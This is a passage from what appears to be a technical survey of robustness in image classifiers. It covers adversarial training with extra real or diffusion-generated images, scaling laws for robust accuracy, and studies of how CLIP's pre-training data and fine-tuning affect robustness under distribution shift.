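| Diffusion model | Any | No reliable evidence yet that it can replace adversarial training. |

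## Is the gain due to pre-training, or to more data and compute?

Adversarial pre-training on ImageNet shows a network 1.28 million labelled images that a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 never sees. The gain may therefore come from the extra images, whether or not the network sees them in a separate first stage. If so, other ways of adding images to adversarial training should raise robust accuracy at least as much. Two such ways are collecting more photographs and labelling them with a classifier, and generating artificial images. Both change only the images in each batch, not the attack or the weight update.

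### Extra photographs with machine-made labels

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, call their method robust self-training:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled images in the ordinary way, without attacks.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled photographs. Some of these pseudo-labels will be wrong.
3. Train a final network adversarially on both sets together.

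The last step minimises

$$\sum_{i} L_{\text{rob}}(\theta, x_i, y_i) + w \sum_{j} L_{\text{rob}}(\theta, \tilde x_j, \tilde y_j)$$

where $L_{\text{rob}}$ is the TRADES loss, the second sum runs over the pseudo-labelled photographs and $w$ sets how much they count. The first step needs no attacks because the photographs to be labelled are unaltered, and ordinary networks are good at classifying those.

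Wrong pseudo-labels do less harm than one might expect. In the cloud model of Schmidt and colleagues, the classifier's weights are the average of each data point multiplied by its label. If two thirds of the pseudo-labels are right, the correct ones pull the average towards the class centre and the wrong ones push it away. The average ends up about a third as long as the centre but points in nearly the same direction, and the length of the weight vector does not affect a linear classifier's decisions. Carmon's group proved that in this model the additional examples needed for robustness can all be unlabelled, though a constant factor more of them are required.

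Real images gave a similar result. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, adversarial training on 73,000 labelled images reached 75.3% robust accuracy at a limit of 4/255. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised it to 86.0%, and using their true labels instead raised it only slightly more, to 86.4%.

For CIFAR-10, the group took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10. They used a classifier to select images that looked like the ten classes and excluded any that were close to test images. Robust accuracy under PGD was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. Ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness, so the extra images improved robustness only because the network trained on attacked versions of them.

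On RobustBench, the self-trained network has 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, 4.6 points above the adversarially pre-trained network from 2019. Both are Wide ResNet 28-10s, and self-training used fewer than half as many extra images. Carmon and colleagues call the networks less directly comparable because the Tiny Images data resemble CIFAR-10 much more closely than shrunken ImageNet images do, and because the training losses differed. Image similarity probably does not explain the whole gap, since self-training still gave a noticeable gain when only half of the added images were relevant to the task.

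### Synthetic images

When suitable photographs are unavailable, a diffusion model can generate new images from the original training set. Gowal and colleagues (2021) added 100 million such images to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and reached 66.10% robust accuracy with a large Wide ResNet 70-16. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, later used a newer generator and reached 70.69% with the same architecture and 50 million images.

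Their generator takes a class as input, so each generated picture has a label. Every training batch mixes original and generated pictures in a fixed ratio. For example, when 30% are originals, an epoch of 50,000 pictures contains 15,000 from CIFAR-10 and 35,000 from the generator. If more pictures are generated, the network sees each one less often, but training takes no longer. This makes it possible to test the effect of the amount of data while keeping the network and the number of training steps fixed.

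The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a Wide ResNet 28-10 after 400 epochs. The middle column is for the version that did best on validation images.

| Generated images | Best version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappears once there are about 500,000 generated images. Preventing overfitting explains only part of the gain, though, because the difference is still 10.2 points in the middle column, where early stopping already protects the baseline. The gain beyond 1 million generated images is small partly because of the length of training. In 400 epochs the network processes 20 million images, at most 16 million of them generated, so it could not have used all 50 million generated images.

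The first row also provides a baseline that the re-evaluation of the 2019 study lacked. This network has the same architecture as the pre-trained one, but it was trained without extra data. Its training was stopped at a good point, and it was tested with AutoAttack. It scored 54.37%, only 0.55 points below the pre-trained network's 54.92%. Wang's training recipe is newer, with TRADES, averaging of the weights over time and slightly softened labels, so this comparison does not measure what pre-training adds under a fixed recipe. But it shows that improvements in training alone can nearly match the 2019 result.

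### Separating data, training time and network size

Longer training helps only if the network has enough different images to learn from. Wang's group varied both with a larger batch size, again with a Wide ResNet 28-10 and AutoAttack:

| | 400 epochs | 800 epochs | 2,400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generated images | 54.57% | 53.13% | not tested |
| 20 million generated images | 63.69% | 65.66% | 67.31% |

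Doubling the training time lowers the best robust accuracy by 1.4 points without generated images and raises it by 2.0 points with them.

Of the 16.1 points between the first cell and the 70.69% record, adding data accounts for 9.1, training six times as long for another 3.6, and the much larger network for most of the remaining 3.4. This division is rough, because the last step also changed the number of images and the length of training, and another order of steps could give different figures. But more than half of the gain comes from adding data, which requires neither a larger network nor more training steps, though making the images takes additional computation.

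RobustBench results support the same conclusion. In April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 entry trained without extra photographs or synthetic images had 58.09% robust accuracy under a perturbation limit of 8/255. In a pair of entries from 2020, adding extra real photographs raised the robust accuracy of a Wide ResNet 70-16 from 57.14% to 65.87%.

### What the generator contributes

Wang's generator for CIFAR-10 was trained only on CIFAR-10, so the gain cannot come from outside information about what cats or trucks look like. More likely, the generator learns which variations are plausible within each class and turns them into new examples, so the classifier can no longer just memorise the 50,000 originals.

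This works only if the generated images are good. A standard measure of their quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 for a perfect match. With a million generated images, robust accuracy rose from 57.78% at an FID of 35.5 to 63.35% at an FID of 1.8. Better images can also reduce the number needed. Gowal and colleagues needed 100 million images from the older generator and 2,000 epochs to reach 63.38% with the same architecture.

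The gain can be much larger when the generator is trained on outside data. Wang and colleagues tested this on TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. Robust accuracy was 21.56% without generated images and 23.40% with a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet. With a generator trained on the full ImageNet, it was 31.30%. The two runs with generated images used different mixes of original and generated images, but that is unlikely to explain most of the nearly 8-point gap between them.

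RobustBench does not count synthetic images as extra data. This is reasonable when the generator was trained only on the target dataset. But a generator trained on a larger dataset is itself a pre-trained model, and its images transfer what it learned to the classifier, as weights do in ordinary pre-training.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

If more data, larger networks and longer training all help, one can ask how far they could take robust accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images from generators of different quality. With rare exceptions, each network saw each image only once. They then fitted a formula for the loss in terms of the number of weights $N$, the number of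 images $D$ and the quality of the images:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\eta}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of training images grows. The third remains however large the network and dataset become. Worse images raise the second and third terms, so a poor generator limits robustness even if it produces unlimited images. According to the fit, the third term is 0.48 for perfect images and 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76, which is close to the best available. The value for perfect images corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 90%.

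The formula also gives the most efficient way to divide a given amount of computation between network size and number of images. The best network size grows as the 0.48 power of the computation and the best number of images as the 0.52 power, so ten times the computation calls for about three times the weights and 3.3 times the images. Training these networks takes about $7822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, compared with about $6ND$ for a language model. One reason is that a convolutional network uses each weight at many positions in an image. Another is that an adversarial step with ten attack iterations takes as much computation as 27 forward passes, compared with 3 for an ordinary step.

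By this measure, Wang's record network was too large for the amount of training it received. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and showed it more images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.59%, 0.9 points higher than Wang's. Another network reached 71.7% without training on any original CIFAR-10 images.

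Their largest network reached 73.71%, the highest reliable figure on RobustBench in April 2026. It was trained on 300 million different synthetic images, some more than once, using more than $10^{21}$ operations. According to the formula, matching human performance would require roughly $10^{30}$ operations, about a billion times as many. Running them would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

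The 90% ceiling is extrapolated far beyond the tested networks. These were all Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with one method, and a better architecture or training method could change the fitted constants. The group therefore recommends developing more efficient methods rather than just adding computation.

### Attacked images that no longer show their label

The ceiling could also be below 100% because some attacked pictures no longer look like their original class. To check this, Bartoldson's group took the 2,629 test pictures that its best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the unaltered ones.

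The human raters' accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked pictures. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 test pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very near the ceiling from the scaling law. The researchers treated an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network, for example because the attack had made a horse look like another animal.

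Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. Some of the network's errors on CIFAR-10 are therefore due to flaws in the test, but the network is still 17 points below people.

The human figure is only a rough estimate. All three people belonged to the research team, and they disagreed with the labels of more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of the images, so the attack did not cause every mistake. The changes were designed to fool a network, and an attack aimed at human vision might lower human accuracy further. The close agreement with the scaling law is encouraging but could be partly accidental, because the human figure comes from attacks on one network, whereas the law describes a network of unlimited size.

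### Robust classifiers and human judgement

A robust network can share some mistakes with people and still classify pictures differently. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently assigned to different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes for a selection of the resulting 1,008 pictures.

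On pictures designed to make two networks disagree, each of the four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. None of the four networks did clearly better than the rest. This is more informative than their average, because two networks that give opposite answers to a two-way question must average 50% agreement with people.

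A fairer test uses networks that were not involved in making the pictures. Seventeen other robust classifiers from RobustBench agreed with individual participants on 67.3% of choices on average, which is better than chance but well below the 81.3% agreement between participants. Hoak, Li and McDaniel similarly found only a weak overall correlation between alignment with human vision and accuracy under AutoAttack across 144 models. So a network could reach the human ceiling on CIFAR-10 and still have different boundaries between classes than people do.

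### ImageNet and web-scale training

CIFAR-10's pictures are tiny, and robustness on full-size photographs is lower even under a smaller limit. Reznik and colleagues give accuracies under AutoAttack at 4/255 for their four ImageNet classifiers:

| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
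| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

All four models were adversarially trained on ImageNet at the same perturbation limit, but their robust accuracy differs by 20 points. This gap cannot be attributed to size alone, because the ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and weaker image augmentation than the others. The figures come from 1,000 validation images, so they have a margin of error of about ±3 points and do not establish which of the top two is more robust. Such small samples are common because the attack is slow. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) reports that running AutoAttack on 1,000 inputs for a single Swin-L took 5.4 hours on one high-end processor.

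AdvXL (2024) and Double Visual Defense (2025) extend adversarial training from ImageNet to web-scale data. Networks trained this way differ from those trained only on ImageNet in the amount of data as well as the training, so comparing them cannot by itself isolate the effect of pre-training.

### Which comparisons are matched

A direct test of pre-training would take one set of outside images, one architecture and one amount of computation. It would use the images first for adversarial pre-training and then, in a second network, mix them into adversarial training on the target task. None of these studies ran that experiment. The closest comparisons each leave something different:

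| Comparison | Same network design | Same training computation | Same images | Difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generated images against 50 million, Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, apart from the generator | No | 10.2 points |
| 400 epochs against 2,400, same group | Yes | No | Yes | 3.6 points |
| Wang's large network against the smaller one of Bartoldson and colleagues | No | Yes | No | 0.9 points |
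| Adversarial pre-training against self-training, Carmon and colleagues | Yes | Not matched | No | 4.6 points |

The first row is the most direct evidence for the rival explanation, because additional images produced a large gain without any pre-trained weights in the classifier. Pre-training may still do more than supply images. For some architectures, adversarial pre-training beat standard pre-training on the same ImageNet images, although it also used more computation.

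Pre-trained features may also contain information that synthetic images do not pass on. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) added a training signal that aligns a classifier's internal features with those of a diffusion model. This consistently improved adversarial training across settings and datasets, beyond what the diffusion model contributed as a source of synthetic images.

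Many tasks can also share one pre-trained backbone, whereas mixing in extra images requires a long adversarial training run for every new task, plus either suitable photographs or a good generator. This advantage of pre-training should be greatest for small datasets, where a generator trained only on the target images has few examples to learn from and extra data must come from elsewhere.

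## Does large-scale pre-training reduce errors under distribution shift?

More training data can also help when no attacker is involved. In 2021, zero-shot CLIP models with only standard pre-training were far more accurate on shifted images than their ImageNet accuracy would predict. Later experiments showed that most of this gain came from the kinds of images in the training set, which limits how much of it carries over to new kinds of images.

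### CLIP against an ordinary network

Radford and colleagues compared their best zero-shot CLIP model, a vision transformer, with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both classify 76.2% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, so ImageNet accuracy cannot explain their different results on the shifted test sets.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0.0 |
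| ImageNetV2 (re-collected photographs) | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet (unusual poses and settings) | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons, sculptures) | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

On ImageNetV2, the line fitted by Recht's group predicts 64.4% accuracy for a network that scores 76.2% on ImageNet. The ResNet-101 scores almost exactly that, and CLIP scores 5.7 points above the prediction. The largest difference in the table, on ImageNet-A, is the least informative, because that dataset's images were selected to fool a ResNet-50. A ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same network, so it probably shares many of the same errors. CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy, averaged over seven shifted sets, with ImageNet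 accuracy measured on the same classes.

CLIP can also gain accuracy because it can use any class name. Two of the seven datasets consist of video frames with broader classes than ImageNet's. To recognise a person, an ImageNet network has to pool its classes for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers, while CLIP can compare the picture with the word "person". Switching to each dataset's own class names raised CLIP's accuracy by 26.9 points on one video dataset, 8.3 on the other and 2.3 on ObjectNet, and left the rest unchanged. These gains are useful in practice but have little to do with robustness to unfamiliar pictures.

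OpenAI conjectured in its announcement of CLIP that ImageNet networks "cheat", like a student who prepares for an exam using only past papers. A zero-shot model has not trained on the benchmark, so it can't learn patterns that hold only there. But CLIP also trained on far more images, which were more varied and had captions instead of labels, and Radford's group acknowledged that any of these differences might explain its robustness.

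### Captions or images?

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness to distribution shift: the number of training images, their distribution, the training captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which compares matched and mismatched image-caption pairs.

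To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers needed a single set of images with both captions and class labels. ImageNet had only labels, but many of its images came from Flickr, and an old release of ImageNet listed their web addresses. The researchers used these to retrieve the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 ImageNet training images. For 94% of them, the text contains the class name.

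The group then trained the same ResNet-50 network on these pictures, once with captions in the style of CLIP and once with class labels. On most of the shifted sets, both kinds of model followed the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. The caption-trained model was also less accurate on ImageNet itself, at 31.5% compared with 48.7% for the label-trained one. Replacing each caption with a template such as "A photo of a {label}" raised the CLIP-style model to 50.5% but did not make it more robust. Starting from the text network of OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions, did not help either.

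These models are weak, which makes the comparison less sensitive than it looks. The caption-trained model classified only 2.7% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly, and at that level a real benefit from captions might be too small to see. A second experiment avoids this problem by starting from data that does produce robust models. YFCC-15M contains about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, and CLIP models trained on it have clearly positive effective robustness. Fang's group replaced CLIP's training with a procedure that hardly uses language:

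1. Train an image network on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that learns to match two altered copies of the same picture.
2. Search the captions for ImageNet class names, and keep only the pictures whose text matches exactly one class. This left 1.7 million pictures, about 11% of the set.
3. Discard the text and fine-tune the network on these pictures as an ordinary classifier.

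Accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on every picture and caption. Effective robustness was also similar, even though training used the same pictures with almost no language.

The other possible explanations were easier to rule out. Taori et al. and Miller et al. had shown that adding images from the same source improves accuracy under distribution shift only as much as its linear trend with in-distribution accuracy predicts. Networks trained on ImageNet with several contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness, which is accuracy above that trend.

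Some prompt wordings increased effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Suppose an ordinary network gets 80% on ImageNet and 68.6% on ImageNetV2, exactly on Recht's line, and someone replaces a fifth of its answers with random guesses. Its accuracies fall to about 64% and 54.9%. The line predicts 50.8% on ImageNetV2 for a network with 64% on ImageNet, so the altered network has an effective robustness of about 4 points, although it is worse on both sets. In over a hundred experiments, changing the prompt had no more effect than this kind of random guessing.

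Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution is almost the only cause, and that captions help indirectly, by allowing training on varied, unlabelled web images. The claim about captions is disputed. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) contradicts it in its title, and later work also suggests that rich captions help somewhat. The YFCC experiment shows that a model trained without captions can be as robust as a CLIP model trained on 15 million images, but it does not rule out a benefit from better captions or much larger models.

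Thao Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found in *Quality Not Quantity* that a model trained on a mixture of two data sources had an effective robustness between those of models trained on each source alone. Adding a less suitable source can therefore lower effective robustness, even though it enlarges the training set.

### Were the sketches new to CLIP?

ImageNet-Sketch is a hard test for a network trained on ImageNet because ImageNet contains very few sketches. CLIP was trained on images from the web, which contains many sketches. It might therefore do well on the shifted test sets because they are not shifted relative to its own training data.

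In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues examined this question using LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. They measured image similarity as the cosine similarity between CLIP vectors. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy also rose with similarity, from 35% on the sketches least similar to their nearest training image to up to 69% on those with a copy in the training data.

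That correlation could have an innocent explanation, since common objects drawn in a common way may be both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web. The group therefore removed the similar images and trained CLIP again:

1. Remove near-duplicates within LAION, which leaves about 200 million images, and add ImageNet's training pictures.
2. For each test picture $t$, find its similarity to the nearest picture in ImageNet's training set, $s(t) = \max_{x \in \text{ImageNet}} \cos(t, x)$.
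3. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to $t$ than $s(t)$.
4. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on what remains.

After the deletions, no test image has a closer match in CLIP's training data than in ImageNet. For ImageNet-Sketch, this meant removing 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy, 68.3%, would be expected to get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so about 30 points of effective robustness remained. Removing the images similar to ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on that set from 72.9% to 69.5%. Photographic sets such as ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 required far fewer deletions, and accuracy on them hardly changed.

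The 2023 study concluded that close matches in the training data explain only a small part of CLIP's performance. But its procedure for removing those matches left many sketches in place. For a test drawing of a dog, the procedure removed the most similar drawings of dogs and kept most drawings of cats, chairs and lorries.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, removed the whole style. The team labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 test-set images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, as renditions. Classifiers trained on these labels then sorted all 200 million images. The team made the classifiers strict enough that about 98% of the images they accepted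 would be correct, and obtained 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. It cleaned the test sets the same way, because some were also mixed.

The table gives the average accuracy of CLIP models trained on 57 million images each:

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
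| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training set contained none. The proportional drop was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would close the gap. Reduced variety in the training set probably does not explain the drop either. The strict filter discarded many genuine photographs, but the model trained on the remainder did slightly better on natural test sets than the one trained on a random selection.

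Adding renditions was also very efficient. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. The random selection did almost as well, although only an estimated 8% to 14% of its images are clear renditions. Its many ambiguous images may also have helped.

### Why the two studies disagree

The 2024 team applied its classifiers to the 2023 training set and found that at least 6.4% of the images were still renditions, down from 7.9% before the deletions. In ImageNet, at least 0.4% were renditions. The deletions had therefore matched ImageNet in how close the nearest training image was to a test image, but not in how common renditions were.

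The measured results are compatible once "new" is clearly defined. CLIP can recognise a drawing of a dog after training on few or no similar drawings of dogs, as long as its training data includes many other drawings and many images of dogs. Recognising drawings in general after training only on photographs is much harder. Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe CLIP's performance in that case as similar to that of ImageNet networks, and conclude that web-scale training has not solved generalisation from one style to another.

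That conclusion applies only to renditions. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs, the model trained only on natural images had as much effective robustness as one trained on the unfiltered collection. Something about web photographs therefore improves robustness on other photographs, even without drawings in the training data. Variety of viewpoint and setting is an obvious candidate, but neither study isolated it. Testing it as the rendition experiment did would require removing, for example, every photograph of a chair lying on its side, and it is harder to train a classifier to find such pictures than to find sketches.

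### Tests designed for web-trained models

Most of the standard test sets for distribution shift were built to differ from ImageNet, so CLIP is better tested on images that are rare on the web. MNIST's handwritten digits are one example. In 2021, OpenAI reported that CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on them was only 88%, compared with 99.75% for people, even though CLIP can read printed text in photographs. CLIP did poorly on this simple dataset because its pre-training images included little like it.

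The CounterAnimal dataset (2024) was built to test for shortcuts that CLIP learned from web data. It groups photographs of each animal by background, pairing a background on which a CLIP model does well with one on which it does much worse. CLIP models with other architectures and training sets also lost accuracy on the harder backgrounds, while networks trained on ImageNet lost less. This shows that models learn different shortcuts from web-scale training. It is weak evidence that CLIP relies on backgrounds more than ImageNet networks do in general, because the pairs were chosen for CLIP's failures, much as the images in ImageNet-A were chosen for a ResNet-50's failures.

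*LAION-C* (2025) is a counterpart to ImageNet-C whose artificial distortions are meant to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale data. It also compares the models with students tested in a psychophysics laboratory. The distortions were hard for current models, but the best models matched or outperformed the best human participants. Large models can therefore handle some changes that they are unlikely to have seen in training. This result may not extend to new styles of depiction, because the distorted images were still photographs.

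### Extrapolation and bias

The benefit of pre-training after fine-tuning varies greatly between distribution shifts. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) tested 55 pre-trained models that had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but the highest on ImageNetV2 was 1.8 points, even though the largest model had a billion weights and was pre-trained on two billion captioned images.

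Cohen-Wang's group argues that pre-training helps a model extrapolate but does not help with bias in the fine-tuning data. A model has to extrapolate when it is given something its fine-tuning data did not contain, such as night-time pictures after training on daytime ones. Biased data can cause errors even when the new images contain nothing unfamiliar, because the model has learned a shortcut from it, for example when 90% of the cats in the data were indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors.

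The argument starts from logistic regression with labels $y = \pm 1$. Fine-tuning minimises

$$L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)} \log\big(1 + e^{-y\, w^\top x}\big), \qquad \nabla L(w) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \frac{y\,x}{1 + e^{y\, w^\top x}}$$

The gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs. As with the leftover random weights that can make a linear classifier easier to attack, training therefore never changes the part of the initial weights at right angles to the subspace $W$ that these inputs span. Within $W$, the loss has a single lowest point (assuming that it has one at all), and gradient descent reaches it from any start. The final weights are therefore

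$$\hat w = w^\star + \mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

where $w^\star$ depends only on the fine-tuning data and the second term only on the starting weights. Pre-training can change how the classifier treats inputs outside $W$, but it has no effect on inputs inside it.

For example, let three numbers describe each picture of a cat or dog. The first measures the animal's visible shape, positive for cats and negative for dogs. The second is +1 indoors and −1 outdoors. The third is a cue that appears only at night, +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and it is 0 in all the fine-tuning pictures, which were taken by day. Suppose fine-tuning gives weights of 2 and 1 to the first two numbers, because most of the cats were indoors. The third weight stays where it started, say 0.1 for a random start and 3 after pre-training on pictures that included night scenes. A positive score means "cat":

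| Picture of a cat | Three numbers | Score, random start | Score, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| By day, outdoors, partly hidden | 0.4, −1, 0 | −0.2 (wrong) | −0.2 (wrong) |
| By night, outdoors, shape invisible | 0, −1, 1 | −0.9 (wrong) | +2.0 (right) |

Pre-training corrects the night-time error but does not change the daytime error, which comes from the fine-tuning data. Both classifiers learned from that data to associate cats with indoor settings.

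This theorem does not apply to deep networks, because fine-tuning changes their features as well as the final-layer weights and usually stops before it converges. Pre-training could, for instance, make an animal's shape so easy to use that the network relies less on the background, but this has to be measured.

### Experiments with both kinds of shift

Cohen-Wang's group first built four artificial shifts from ImageNet. Two added no new content. In one, a colour tint predicted the class during training but not at test time, and in the other, the class frequencies changed. The remaining two added new content, either a tint absent from training or upside-down pictures. The researchers fine-tuned two pre-trained transformers, one of them CLIP, in three ways each and compared them with the same architecture trained from scratch. Effective robustness was close to zero on the shifts without new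 content, even when the researchers varied the strength of the bias, and substantial on the shifts with new content.

To study natural shifts, researchers trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet pictures from those in a shifted dataset, then used it to divide the shifted dataset into pictures that could have come from ImageNet and pictures that could not. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pre-training helped much more with the pictures that looked unlike ImageNet's. On ImageNetV2, it helped little with either group, probably because even the pictures the classifier could tell apart contained nothing really new.

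The theory concerns models after fine-tuning, so zero-shot CLIP's lead of nearly 6 points on ImageNetV2 does not contradict it. A zero-shot model has no fine-tuning data whose biases it could pick up. How much of CLIP's lead remains after fine-tuning is a separate question.

"Extrapolation" here means going beyond the fine-tuning data. The LAION experiments indicate that the pre-training data often has to include the kinds of images that the fine-tuning data lacks. In the example with cats and dogs, the useful weight of 3 came from pictures taken at night in the pre-training data. A model pre-trained only on daytime pictures would not have had this advantage.

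### Correcting the bias separately

If pre-training and bias correction address different errors, combining them should help more than using either alone. Cohen-Wang et al. tested this on satellite images. The training images date from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017, and some regions are poorly represented, so the dataset has both a shift in time and a regional bias. They scored each model by its accuracy in its worst region. Starting from CLIP and retraining the final layer on group-balanced data each improved effective robustness. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, and combining them corrected most of the errors that either method corrected alone.

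A second experiment replaced the biased data altogether. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier of hair colour can use gender as a shortcut and then fail on blond men. The effective robustness of CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA was barely higher than that of networks trained from scratch. The researchers then made a tiny dataset by digitally changing the hair in portraits of women from blond to another colour, or the reverse, and keeping both versions, so that the two classes differed only in hair colour. Fine-tuning CLIP on just 64 of these images produced a classifier that was both accurate and robust.

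All 64 images showed women, yet the classifier also worked on men. Networks trained from scratch on the edited portraits were robust too, but they needed many more examples to reach comparable accuracy and generalised less well from women to men. Pre-training therefore makes careful data collection practical, since a team can check 64 images by hand but not a full dataset. However, the experiment covers one simple attribute that image-editing software can change cleanly. Many biases are harder to edit out, such as the link between a disease and the hospital that treats it.

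### Biases from pre-training

Pre-training data can also be biased. Salman and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, found that a pre-trained model's bias can persist after fine-tuning, even when that bias has been deliberately removed from the new dataset. They observed this both with biases they had planted and with those in models pre-trained on standard datasets such as ImageNet.

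The logistic-regression result shows one way this can happen. Gradient descent leaves the initial weights unchanged in every direction that the fine-tuning data does not cover, whether those weights are helpful or harmful. If pre-training had given the night-time cue a weight of −3 in the earlier example, no number of daytime pictures would have corrected it. Removing a pattern from the fine-tuning data can even preserve the inherited bias, because the model is then never trained on an example in which the pattern leads to the wrong answer. Correcting the bias would take fine-tuning pictures in which the pattern appears equally often with every class.

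## How much of that robustness survives fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it more accurate on ImageNet but removes nearly all of its lead on ImageNetV2. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, tested the largest CLIP model before and after fine-tuning. To see what their figures mean for effective robustness, one needs a baseline that also holds at high accuracy. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted one to ordinary ImageNet networks. It relates accuracy on ImageNet, $a$, to accuracy on ImageNetV2, $a'$, slightly better than a straight line does:

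$$\log\frac{a'}{1-a'} = 0.9225\,\log\frac{a}{1-a} - 0.4896$$

| CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Predicted for ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 64.7% | +5.8 | 73.4% |
| New final layer only | 85.2% | 75.8% | 75.5% | +0.3 | 72.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 76.8% | 76.9% | −0.1 | 68.6% |

Fine-tuning is still worthwhile on ImageNetV2, where it raises accuracy by 6.3 points, but the fine-tuned model is no more robust than an ordinary network with the same ImageNet accuracy. On the other four sets, full fine-tuning lowers accuracy, for example from 89.0% to 79.8% on ImageNet-R and from 77.7% to 65.4% on ImageNet-A.

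### During fine-tuning

Andreassen's group tested models after every epoch to find when the advantage disappears. Most were large ResNets, some pre-trained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million labelled images. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose early in fine-tuning, peaked, and fell to zero by the end. Networks trained from random weights never had any. Larger models and larger pre-training sets gave higher peaks.

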